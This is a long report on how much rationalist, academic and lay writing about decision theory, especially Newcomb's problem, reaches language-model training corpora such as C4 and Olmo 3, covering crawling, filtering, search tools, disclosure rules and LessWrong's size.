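# How much rationalist, academic and lay writing on decision theory is in language models' training data

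## Decision-theory writing and how web pages become training data

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have argued about it in journals and books for decades. Since about 2009, people who call themselves rationalists have also written about it on the internet forum LessWrong and the blogs around it. People outside both groups argue about it casually, and often, under videos and on message boards. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large bodies of text. This text comes mostly from the web and includes some of all three kinds of writing. Nobody appears to have published a count of how much of each it contains, so an answer has to come from what builders disclose about their training text, and from estimates where they don't disclose enough.

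Builders call such a body of text a corpus and measure it in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words.

### Newcomb's problem and the rival theories

The camps disagree most visibly over Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and she has since left. The agent can take both boxes or only box B.

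A follower of evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that you had taken only box B would be worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Learning that you had taken both would be worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box. Yost and Mebius set the two sums equal in *the obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video for the YouTube channel Veritasium, and found that one-boxing has the higher average payoff once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, just above chance.

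Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act that causes the best expected results, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If *q* is the probability that box B already holds the million, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The causal theorist therefore takes both. Defenders of the theory generally concede that one-boxers end up richer, but they reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality.

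Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a rationalist research group. Under this theory, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would turn out best. An accurate predictor has a model of the same function, so the two outputs match, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the function's output is "one box", the model's output was "one box" too, and the money is there. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out on LessWrong in 2009, is closely related. Under it, the agent chooses the policy that looks best in advance, before learning which situation she is in. Its followers also take one box.

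Functional and evidential decision theory disagree in some cases. Suppose that a lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential theorist refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke, because it does no harm and a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. But evidential and functional theorists both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so a passage in training text that favours one box does not reveal which literature it came from. Work on evidential decision theory is mainly in academic philosophy, while work on functional and updateless decision theory is mostly on LessWrong.

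### Three classes of writing

Rationalist writing means text from LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, and the blogs around them. Academic writing means journal papers, scholarly books, preprints and scholarly encyclopedias. Lay writing means discussion by people who write neither as scholars nor within the rationalist community. These definitions are based mostly on venue because a corpus often includes a page's web address but not its author's profession.

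Some writing is easy to classify by where it was published. A philosopher's post on LessWrong counts as rationalist writing. So does *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on GreaterWrong (an alternative front end to LessWrong), even though nearly every figure in it comes from a survey of academic philosophers.

Rationalist papers on arXiv, the preprint server, are harder to classify. *Functional Decision Theory* is academic writing by venue, but it defends a theory that developed on a forum. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), another preprint, cites a LessWrong post alongside articles from *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis* and the *Philosophical Review*. Anyone who used the arXiv total to judge what academics think would attribute to them a view that few of them developed. The classification can stay as it is, but such preprints should be counted separately wherever a dataset allows it.

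This report classes Wikipedia articles as lay writing because anyone may write them and Wikipedia, unlike the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, is not a scholarly encyclopedia. The articles still rely heavily on journals. Dataset builders often include Wikipedia as a separate source and report its size, which makes the amount of Wikipedia text easier to estimate.

A Reddit thread that quotes a journal article also counts as lay writing, including the quotation, because a corpus normally stores the page as one document. The same applies to threads on smaller forums, such as *Newcomb's Paradox* on The Philosophy Forum, where a poster compares the wording of the Veritasium video with Nozick's original paper and argues that the two problems are different.

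Academics' blogs are the hardest pages to classify as rationalist, academic or lay. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) is a post by an academic on the group blog Crooked Timber, with 81 reader comments on the same page. On the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, what looks like a reader's comment refers people to a rationalist essay and to the functional decision theory paper. These pages are classed as lay by elimination, because a blog post is not a paper, book, preprint or encyclopedia entry. The label fits poorly, and counting them as academic would be just as defensible if the choice were disclosed.

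A narrow test for decision-theory writing is whether the text names a decision theory. A broader test would take in everyday reasoning about choices, such as discussions of insurance or a job offer, which no search could separate from the rest of human conversation. But the narrow test misses some relevant texts. In *What's your choice in Newcomb's problem?*, a thread on a small discussion site, the poster describes the boxes and gives the causal theorist's argument for taking both without naming the theory. Because casual writers often don't label their theories, while scholars and rationalists do, a count by name gives a minimum for lay writing and a more accurate figure for academic and rationalist writing.

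### How each group answers

The balance of rationalist, academic and lay writing matters because the three groups do not all think alike. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, quotes Nozick's remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over whether to take one box or both. Later polls show that the split depends heavily on who is asked.

Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about Newcomb's problem in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which had a hundred questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 answered the question. The other 714, or 40%, skipped it or did not know the problem well enough, compared with only 49 for the trolley problem, so Newcomb's problem is a specialist topic even within philosophy. For rationalists, the LessWrong post *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes a collection of polls by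 Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. The collection includes two of the forum's annual surveys, which had 1,195 responses in 2012 and 3,083 in 2016.

| Who answered | Sample | One box | Two boxes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | PhilPapers |
| Decision theorists among them | 48 | 21% | 73% | *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* |
| LessWrong members | two annual surveys | a very large majority | few | *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* |
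| Veritasium's audience | more than 24,000 | about 67% | about 33% | Yost and Mebius |

The rows are not quite comparable. The philosophers could endorse more than one option, and about 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. If those other answers are excluded, about 44% of philosophers and 22% of decision theorists are one-boxers. The video's voters were self-selected, as were the 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* after Martin Gardner's column on the problem in the 1970s. Of those readers, 74% would have taken one box. Oesterheld and Treutlein's largest polls were closest to an even split, but the later Veritasium poll does not fit that pattern. Lay people do seem to favour one box, but how strongly is uncertain.

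The polls also measure how many people hold each view, not how much text argues for it. Specialists presumably write most of the academic text on the subject, which would tilt it further towards two boxes than the figure for all philosophers suggests. However, a paper defending two boxes will usually spend pages on the case for one. According to the post on polls, it is also unclear whether most LessWrong respondents chose one box because the forum persuaded them or because it attracted people who would have done so anyway. Still, the figures indicate that more academic text probably means more arguments for two boxes, while more rationalist text means more for one. Lay text also leans towards one box, but with much less theory behind it.

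### From web page to training text

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. Developers still start from it; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model whose web text comes from Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

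Common Crawl holds only part of the web, and only part of any one site. It scores each domain by harmonic centrality, which rises as more domains link to it directly or through a few other domains, and it collects more pages from domains with higher scores. As of Baack's report, each monthly crawl captured three to five billion URLs, about half of which earlier crawls had already fetched. Wikipedia always scores high enough to be included, but a philosopher's personal page with only a few inbound links may appear in one crawl and not the next. Dataset builders who combine many crawls recover some of the pages that any single crawl misses.

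Site administrators can also block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors may read. Common Crawl respects it. Baack named Facebook and the *New York Times* among the domains that blocked Common Crawl from most or all of their pages, and expected more to do the same.

The crawler saves a page's underlying code, so the next step is to extract the readable text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but many builders prefer to do their own extraction. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which documents a Turkish-language model, attributes this to the menus and boilerplate in Common Crawl's version. Extraction can also change how much of each class of writing a page contributes. A tool that keeps only the main body of the Crooked Timber page could keep the academic's post and discard the 81 comments.

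The next steps are filtering and deduplication. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best public record of their effect. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, which software detects by comparing overlapping runs of words, reduced it to 9.8 billion. The institute then cut repeated passages from the remaining documents, about 14% of their text. Finally, it scored every page with a quality classifier, a program trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text.

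These stages do not always come in the same order. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar pipeline, built from 99 crawls, that removes duplicates globally at the end. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies before most other filtering, which left 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents, or 22%. The same step kept 33% in Olmo 3, where the text had already been filtered. Percentages from different projects can therefore be compared only if they refer to the same point in the process.

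The last step is mixing, in which builders decide how much of each source to include and how many times to repeat it. Olmo 3's developers trained many small models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of benchmark tasks, and fitted equations that predict the score of any mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted score, limiting any source to roughly four to seven repetitions. They divided web pages into 24 topic groups and repeated higher-quality pages more often. Nobody in such a process chooses an amount of decision theory, so the weight a LessWrong post receives depends on its topic group and quality score. The benchmarks used to choose these settings measure such things as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

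The resulting number of repetitions varies widely by source. The arXiv papers in Olmo 3's pool held 21.4 billion tokens, and the final mix contains 50.8 billion tokens of them, so each was used about 2.4 times on average. Web pages were reduced from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion, an average of 0.55 uses. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that makes 0.89 of a pass through each source and uses no document twice, though near-copies shared by two of the sources remain.

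### Calculating a class's share

These steps combine into one formula. For each class, multiply four quantities:

**available tokens × fraction crawled × fraction kept × repetitions**

Each class's share is its product divided by the sum of all three products. "Available" means decision-theory text in a form a builder could in principle obtain. "Kept" covers extraction, filtering and deduplication together. The result is a share of decision-theory writing, not of the whole corpus, where the subject must be a very small part.

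One class of writing can have five times as much text as another and still contribute only slightly more training tokens. In an invented example, the first class has 100 million available tokens. Crawlers reach half of them, builders keep a tenth of those, and the model trains on the remainder twice, so the class contributes 10 million tokens. The second class has 20 million available tokens. Crawlers reach nine-tenths of them, builders keep half of those, and the model trains on the remainder once, so the class contributes 9 million.

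Each source's share of the training data also depends on how much the rest of the data grows or shrinks. In Olmo 3, arXiv papers were 0.23% of the pool's tokens and 0.86% of the final mix. Their share rose nearly fourfold with only 2.4 repetitions because the total number of tokens also shrank.

One class of writing may reach a corpus by several routes. An academic paper, for example, can arrive as an arXiv source file, as a PDF from a separate crawl, or as a web page. The formula must then be applied to each route separately and the results added to get the class total. All four factors must also be based on token counts, but many published figures use document counts instead.

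Science PDFs make up about 1% of the documents in Olmo 3's pool but about 10% of its tokens. That works out to an average of roughly 9,600 tokens for a PDF and 840 for a web page. If decision-theory writing followed those averages, a hundred journal papers would contain as many tokens as more than 1,100 web pages, and counting documents instead of tokens would make the academic class look far smaller than it is. Within LessWrong, too, a long essay can contain more tokens than dozens of short comments.

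Tokens are the better unit because models train on tokens. In the OPEN-1B run, the software joined documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so a paper of average length would fill more than two windows, while several short posts would fit in one. To hit a target share in tokens, the builders had to divide each source's chance of selection by the average length of its documents, because otherwise sources with long documents would have taken up more of the training text than planned.

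## What dataset records show: C4 and the disclosures of closed developers

Working out how much of a corpus comes from one class of writing requires knowing which websites supplied the text and how many tokens each contributed. Only the developers know this for the corpora behind commercial chatbots. But outsiders have searched C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, both by website and by phrase. Google researchers designed it to train a model called T5.

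C4 comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). Google released the scripts for building it but not the text. Running them costs thousands of dollars, so researchers at the Allen Institute for AI did it once and published the result. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), they give its size at three stages. Before cleaning, the English pages came to 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. Applying every cleaning rule except the blocklist left 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The blocklist, which discards any page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms, reduced that to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. In total, cleaning kept a third of the documents but only 11% of the tokens.

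The blocklist removed 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens at that stage. The discarded pages must have averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining pages averaged about 430. Some of the long pages were presumably adult pages stuffed with keywords. But any long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single occurrence removes the whole page. A forum post with a hundred comments is more likely to be removed than a journal article of the same length, because journals rarely print obscenities. Another of Google's rules discards any page with a curly bracket, because that character usually signals program code. Formulas written in LaTeX, the markup language of mathematics, also use curly brackets, so the rule may have removed some of the more technical decision theory from C4, including both forum posts and university pages.

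### The Washington Post's ranking

In April 2023 the *Washington Post* published "Inside the secret list of websites", which ranks C4's websites by number of tokens and lets readers look up any domain. Two *Post* journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, explain their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They began with the 1,000 largest domains, found that these held only 8% of the tokens, and went back to the Allen Institute for all 15.7 million. They merged the mobile and language versions of each site, so that en.m.wikipedia.org and en.wikipedia.org became one entry. The analytics firm Similarweb categorized about 10 million of the domains but could not place the rest, often because the sites had gone offline.

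Because 92% of the tokens come from outside the top 1,000 sites, a ranking by domain is more useful for measuring some kinds of writing than others. Rationalist writing is concentrated on a handful of domains, whose token counts a reader can look up and add together. Academic writing is spread across journals, repositories and university pages, but many of these have recognisable addresses. Casual arguments about Newcomb's problem could be on any of several million small sites, which are too many to look up.

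Apart from those mobile and language versions, the ranking treats subdomains as separate sites. LawNext's *What Makes LLM-Based AI So Smart* (2023), a legal technology blog post, first listed several legal databases individually. A reader then pointed out that at least three belonged to one publisher, Justia, whose combined 92 million tokens would have put it in about fifth place. Because plato.stanford.edu has its own entry, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* can be counted separately from the rest of Stanford University. A total for rationalist writing, however, has to include every subdomain and mirror, such as GreaterWrong.

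Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, discussed the ranking in a post titled "Philosophy Sites in the Google Dataset Used to Train Some LLMs". In response, a philosophy blogger looked up his own pages and reported the result in *A fair showing* (2023). His blog and the pages around it ranked 612,096th, with about 38,000 tokens. His previous blog ranked 625,716th, with about 37,000, and he estimated that the two together would have ranked around 300,000th.

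To turn such a count into a share, divide it by the size of the corpus:

**38,000 ÷ 156,000,000,000 = 0.000024%**

That is one token in every 4.1 million. The blog still ranks in the top 4% of C4's domains, because most domains contribute almost nothing. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) did the same for his own site, and his figures appear below with some others. The percentile figures come from *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a study of ten corpora that counted tokens slightly differently.

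| Domain | Rank | Tokens | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justia, subdomains combined | about 5 | 92 million | 0.059% |
| Willison's site | 106,649 | 189,767 | 0.00012% |
| Domain at the 99th percentile | about 157,000 | 137,117 | 0.00009% |
| The philosophy blog | 612,096 | about 38,000 | 0.000024% |
| Median domain | about 7.8 million | 964 | 0.0000006% |

Chen and Schaul's account gives no figures for lesswrong.com, plato.stanford.edu or philpapers.org, but the Post's ranking limits how many tokens each can have. Google Patents, Wikipedia, Scribd and the *New York Times* hold the first four places. If a site with 92 million tokens would rank fifth, no philosophy site or rationalist forum can have much more than that, which is about 0.06% of C4.

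A second estimate for LessWrong gives nearly the same upper limit. Harley-ml's *lesswrong*, a copy of the forum's posts since 2009 on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 96.4 million tokens. If C4 contained all of those posts, without their comments, they would make up 0.06% of it. The true figure must be lower, because C4's snapshot predates many of the posts and a single crawl rarely captures a whole site.

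The lower limit is less certain. The average post in that copy has about 3,600 tokens, or 2,000 words, so about 40 to 70 average posts would put LessWrong among the top 1% of C4's domains, and it is very probably among them. This leaves a range from about 0.0001% to 0.06%, a factor of nearly 700, which only a lookup of the domain can narrow. Most of the site's text is about other subjects, so decision theory must account for only a fraction of the amount the lookup finds.

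*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found C4 heavily skewed towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news, with most of its documents published after 2011. The founding papers on Newcomb's problem were published decades earlier, so C4 probably contains their arguments mainly as retold on later web pages. C4 is also small by current standards, with 156 billion tokens, about 3% of the 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages in Olmo 3's final mix. The Post's ranking is good evidence about one snapshot under one set of filters, but weaker evidence about the training data of a 2026 model.

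### Counting by domain and searching for phrases

Elazar and colleagues built two tools, one for counting and one for searching, and ran them on ten corpora. The counting tool splits a corpus into pieces, tallies each piece on a separate processor and adds up the tallies. The count is exact when the tool can hold all the possible values in memory, as it can with domain names. When there are too many values, as with ten-word sequences, the tool first compresses each one into a short code. Two sequences occasionally receive the same code, which makes the counts somewhat less accurate.

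Ranked by number of documents, the *New York Times* was the largest source of web pages in C4, yet it supplied less than 0.05% of them. One of the ten most common ten-word sequences in C4 is part of a notice that many blogs print beneath their posts, "You can follow any responses to this entry through". Blog pages, where both academics and laypeople argue, must be plentiful in C4, although the notice does not show whether the reader comments survived extraction.

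Counting by domain requires web addresses, and only five of the ten corpora supplied them. The Pile, which many open models trained on, has none. It labels each document by component instead, which shows where a document came from when the component corresponds to a single source, but works poorly when thousands of sites share one label.

Two corpora may not be independent, even where addresses exist. RedPajama, an imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA, has 15,658,463 domains in the study, and C4 has 15,668,300. The median domain has 963 tokens in RedPajama and 964 in C4. The figures are almost identical because RedPajama contains a copy of C4, and most of its other web text evidently lacked usable addresses. Looking up LessWrong in both would therefore give nearly the same number. The main visible difference is that arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of RedPajama's total. Elazar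 and colleagues call this a share of documents, but the accompanying chart measures tokens, and a share of tokens is more plausible because papers are long.

The search tool finds and counts every document that contains a given word or phrase. It uses an inverted index, which lists the documents where each word occurs. A user can also combine terms, for example to find documents that contain "Newcomb" and "predictor" but not "college".

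*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can count *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words or tokens) of any length across a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which treats the text from each position in the corpus onwards as an entry and sorts all the entries alphabetically. This puts every occurrence of "causal decision theory" in one unbroken block. To find where the block starts, the software looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the start, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion, and finding the end takes about another 40. The count is the number of entries in the block.

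This method counts every occurrence of a phrase, whereas a search by document counts each matching document once. A journal article that uses "causal decision theory" sixty times adds sixty to the first count and one to the second. Academics tend to repeat technical terms, so counting occurrences would favour their writing over a forum thread that mentions the theory once and argues about it at length.

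No one seems to have published a count of "Newcomb's problem" or "causal decision theory" in any large corpus. Elazar and colleagues searched mainly for benchmark questions and personal data. The Post's journalists, who could also search C4's full text, reported 72,000 mentions of "swastika" and 200 million copyright symbols. Anyone with the same access could have searched for the names of the decision theories within minutes.

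*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on infini-gram, that takes a model's response and finds passages in the model's training text with the same wording. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps. The software divides the response into tokens and, from each token that begins a word, searches for the longest run of text that also appears in the corpus. It trims runs that end in the middle of a word and drops any that fall inside a longer match. It then ranks the documents that contain the matches by how much distinctive vocabulary they share with the response. In the survey's example, a model's short biography of Celine Dion yields several matches, including one covering her birthplace and the start of her career.

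One could ask such a model about Newcomb's problem and check whether its wording matches forum posts, journal papers or Wikipedia, but nobody appears to have reported doing this. The experiment would show where particular phrases occur but not how much of each class of writing the corpus contains, and it would work only for models with open training data.

The method also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a rival method on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of 7 tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method's. Each renamed variable broke one long match into short ones that many files shared.

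Retellings of Newcomb's problem vary similarly. LessWrong writers often call the predictor Omega, while philosophers have used "the Being" or "the predictor", and the boxes' contents and labels also differ between authors. The code experiment does not measure how badly this would affect matching in English prose, where writers change far more than names. But a model that had learned its view from LessWrong could state it in new words, leaving no passage long enough for OLMoTrace to match.

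### What a phrase count misses

A search for "Newcomb's problem" finds only text that uses that name. Writers also call it Newcomb's paradox or the Newcomb problem, and software may treat straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. A careful count would search for all the variants and include each matching document only once.

Finding pages that describe Newcomb's problem without naming it requires a different search. To look for benchmark questions in a corpus, Elazar and colleagues tested whether all the parts of a question appeared in one document. The same test could look for pages containing "predictor", "boxes" and "million", which would find these descriptions along with some unrelated pages about lotteries or game shows. Elazar and colleagues regarded their own results as an upper limit on exact matches, because the parts of a question can appear in one document by chance.

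Searching for abbreviations returns far more false matches. CDT and EDT stand for causal and evidential decision theory, but also for Central and Eastern Daylight Time. In a corpus full of American news, most appearances of EDT must be timestamps. Even the full phrase "decision theory" matches text about statistics and business management courses that never mention Newcomb.

Reading a random sample of the hits can correct for this. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind of personal data by hand and scaled down their totals to match. Their hits for email addresses were right 99% of the time in C4 but only 43% in the Pile, so an error rate measured in one corpus cannot be applied to another.

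Suppose a search of C4 found 10,000 documents containing "decision theory", and 60 of 100 sampled documents were about the philosophical debate. The estimate would be 6,000 documents, with a margin of error of about 1,000. Those documents would contain 2.6 million tokens if they averaged 430 tokens each, as C4 documents do. They would contain 32 million if they averaged 5,300, as documents do in peS2o, a corpus of academic papers in the same study. Uncertainty about document length would therefore affect the token estimate much more than sampling error would.

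A phrase count also doesn't show who wrote the text. A count of "LessWrong" is a poor guide to how much of the forum a corpus contains, because journalists use the name in articles published elsewhere and most posts on the forum never use it. Neither phrase counts nor domain counts identify copied text. When a blogger copies three paragraphs from a philosophy encyclopedia, a domain count attributes them to the blog, and a phrase search finds the terms on both sites.

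Estimating the share that each class contributes requires combining the two methods. One would use addresses to select documents from sites such as lesswrong.com and alignmentforum.org, search those documents for decision-theory terms, and add up the tokens in the ones that match. This is feasible for C4, which has both addresses and text. However, it would count all the tokens in a long post even if only one paragraph concerned decision theory, and it would not assign most lay writing to any class.

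### Comparing one corpus with another

Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, released two datasets that make it much easier to study how a site's treatment changes from one corpus to the next. The first gives statistics for each domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, before any corpus builder has filtered them. The second lists the web addresses of the documents in C4, RefinedWeb (made by the developers of the Falcon models) and CulturaX, a multilingual collection.

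For a given site, the first set shows how many pages the crawler collected, and the second shows how many of them each corpus kept. Dividing the second count by the first gives a survival rate, which is close to the "fraction kept" in the formula for a class's share. If half of the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s pages and a tenth of LessWrong's survived, the filters would have kept the encyclopedia's pages at five times the rate of LessWrong's.

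Raw page counts are misleading because the corpora differ so much in size. The Hugging Face collection *LLM-training-URLs*, from nhagar, has 365 million entries for C4, 968 million for RefinedWeb and 7.18 billion for CulturaX. The last column of the table shows how many pages a site would need in each corpus to have the same share of documents.

| Corpus | Language | Addresses | Pages for a share of ten per million |
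|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | English | 365 million | 3,650 |
| RefinedWeb | English | 968 million | 9,680 |
| CulturaX | 167 languages | 7.18 billion | 71,800 |

A site could have ten times as many pages in CulturaX as in C4 and still make up only half as large a share of the dataset. Some of that drop would reflect language rather than quality, because CulturaX includes text in 167 languages, which lowers every English site's share. It would be fairer to compare C4 with only the English part of CulturaX.

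Dates also complicate the survival rates. C4 draws on one month, so its natural baseline is the April 2019 crawl alone, but a corpus made from many crawls has no obvious baseline. Monthly crawls overlap so much that adding up 96 months of LessWrong pages would count the same posts repeatedly and make the survival rate look far too low. C4 also could not have contained posts that LessWrong published after April 2019, so their absence is not evidence about its filters.

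The address lists give numbers of documents, not tokens, so converting each result to tokens requires an average document length. Dividing total tokens by total documents gives about 430 tokens per document for C4 and about 880 for CulturaX, which *Datasets for Large Language Models* puts at 6.3 trillion tokens. Neither average is likely to fit a site of long essays. The same division would give the wrong average for RefinedWeb, because the survey's figure of 5 trillion tokens refers to the full corpus, while RefinedWeb's developers released only an extract.

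Some of the corpora are also built from others. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, notes that CulturaX derives from OSCAR and from mC4, the multilingual version of C4. It also describes Zyda, which merges RefinedWeb, C4 and arXiv papers with SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. C4's text therefore reached Zyda both directly and through RedPajama. A page about Newcomb's problem that passed Google's filters for C4 had a good chance of appearing in several later collections, while a page that failed them could appear only in collections whose builders went back to Common Crawl, as many now do. If a site is prominent in several of these corpora, that is partly because they share sources.

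### What closed developers disclose

None of these tools works on corpora that developers keep private. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that OpenAI and Google revealed little about the sources, size or contents of the training data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then their leading models. Two laws have since required developers to publish more.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

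The template separates public datasets, licensed data, data the provider scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic (model-generated) data. A provider has to name the large public datasets it used. For scraped text, it has to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, but small and medium-sized companies only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

C4 gives an idea of what such a list would reveal. A tenth of its domains is about 1.6 million names, which would include the philosophy blog with 38,000 tokens and almost certainly LessWrong and the *Stanford Encyclopedia*. The limit for smaller companies is 1,000 names, the same number as in the Post's first list, which covered 8% of C4's tokens.

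The template is of limited use for measuring how much decision theory is in training data. The provider lists names without token counts, so a reader could learn that a model had trained on LessWrong but not whether the forum supplied ten thousand tokens or fifty million. The list also covers only pages that the provider scraped or paid someone to scrape. A company that took its web text from Common Crawl can report the archive as a public dataset, leaving readers to guess which pages passed the company's filters.

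California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that gives the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law does not require a list of websites, and a phrase such as "publicly available web pages" could refer to LessWrong posts, open-access journal articles or Reddit threads.

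The system cards that developers publish with their models, mainly to report safety tests, are similarly general. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gives a cutoff of March 2025 for its web data and also lists data from contractors, data from users who agreed to share their conversations, and text generated by Anthropic. Google's for Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists types of content, such as web documents, code and images. None of the three cards names LessWrong, the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, PhilPapers or any philosophy blog as a source of training data, and none divides its web text by subject. It is uncertain whether these companies' EU summaries name any of these sites. If a summary did, it would establish that the site was in the training data,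 but the amount would still have to be estimated from open corpora.

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a leaked spreadsheet from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written training material. infoDOCKET's *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (2025) summarises the story. The spreadsheet listed which websites gig workers could use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The list permitted more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred others, including Reddit and the *New York Times*. Anthropic said it had not known of the spreadsheet and that a vendor had created it.

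These rules favoured established institutions over casual discussion, which would tend to help academic writing and hurt lay writing at that stage. But they governed only what one vendor's workers could consult, so the ban on Reddit does not imply that Anthropic excluded it from the much larger body of web text its models had already learned from.

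## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a source

Rationalist writing is the easiest of the three classes to measure before any crawler or filter has reached it, because most of it is on one website that lets software download its posts. A May 2026 crawl of LessWrong, available on Hugging Face, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. Some of these are older than LessWrong, which imported many posts and their comments from Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006.

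The crawl collected only what a visitor without an account can see, so it has no drafts, unlisted posts or posts that moderators had not approved. It also leaves out the site's wiki articles and shortform, the running threads where users post brief notes and argue about them. About 12% of the posts are link posts, which point to a page elsewhere and sometimes contain little text of their own. Posts from rationalist blogs appear only if the bloggers copied them to the site.

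### The site's size in tokens

The average post in the crawl has 1,324 words and the average comment has 106.

**Posts: 45,933 × 1,324 = 60.8 million words**

**Comments: 906,338 × 106 = 96.1 million words**

Comments make up 61% of the 157 million words. Posts vary widely around the averages. The median post has 577 words and four comments, while the longest thread has 2,001 comments.

The whole site comes to between 204 million and 280 million tokens, depending on the ratio of tokens to words. Harley-ml's copy of the forum's posts averages 1.79 tokens per word with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gives the higher figure. The lower figure uses a common rule of thumb for English prose, about 1.3. Links, formulas and leftover formatting may explain the difference between the ratios. The higher figure equals 0.006% of the web text in Olmo 3's final mix.

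The Harley-ml copy has only 58% as many posts as the May crawl but 89% as many words. If it is a subset of the crawl, and the words in both were counted the same way, the posts it lacks average about 350 words. Leaving short posts out of a dataset would therefore remove little of the posts' text, whereas leaving out the comments would remove more than half of the site's text.

### How much of it is decision theory

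LessWrong users tag posts by subject, so the tags give a rough count for each subject. The site lists 590 posts under "Decision theory", 84 under "Newcomb's Problem", 61 under "Functional Decision Theory", 52 under "Updateless Decision Theory" and 36 under "Timeless Decision Theory", an earlier theory by Yudkowsky that led to functional decision theory.

One post can have several tags, so adding these numbers would count some posts two or three times. The total is between 590, if every post under the four narrower tags also has the general one, and 823, if none of them does. It is probably much closer to 590, because dozens of the posts under the general tag name Newcomb or one of the forum's own theories in their titles. A total of 590 would be about 1.3% of the posts in the crawl. By comparison, 20,017 posts, or about 44%, are tagged as being about artificial intelligence.

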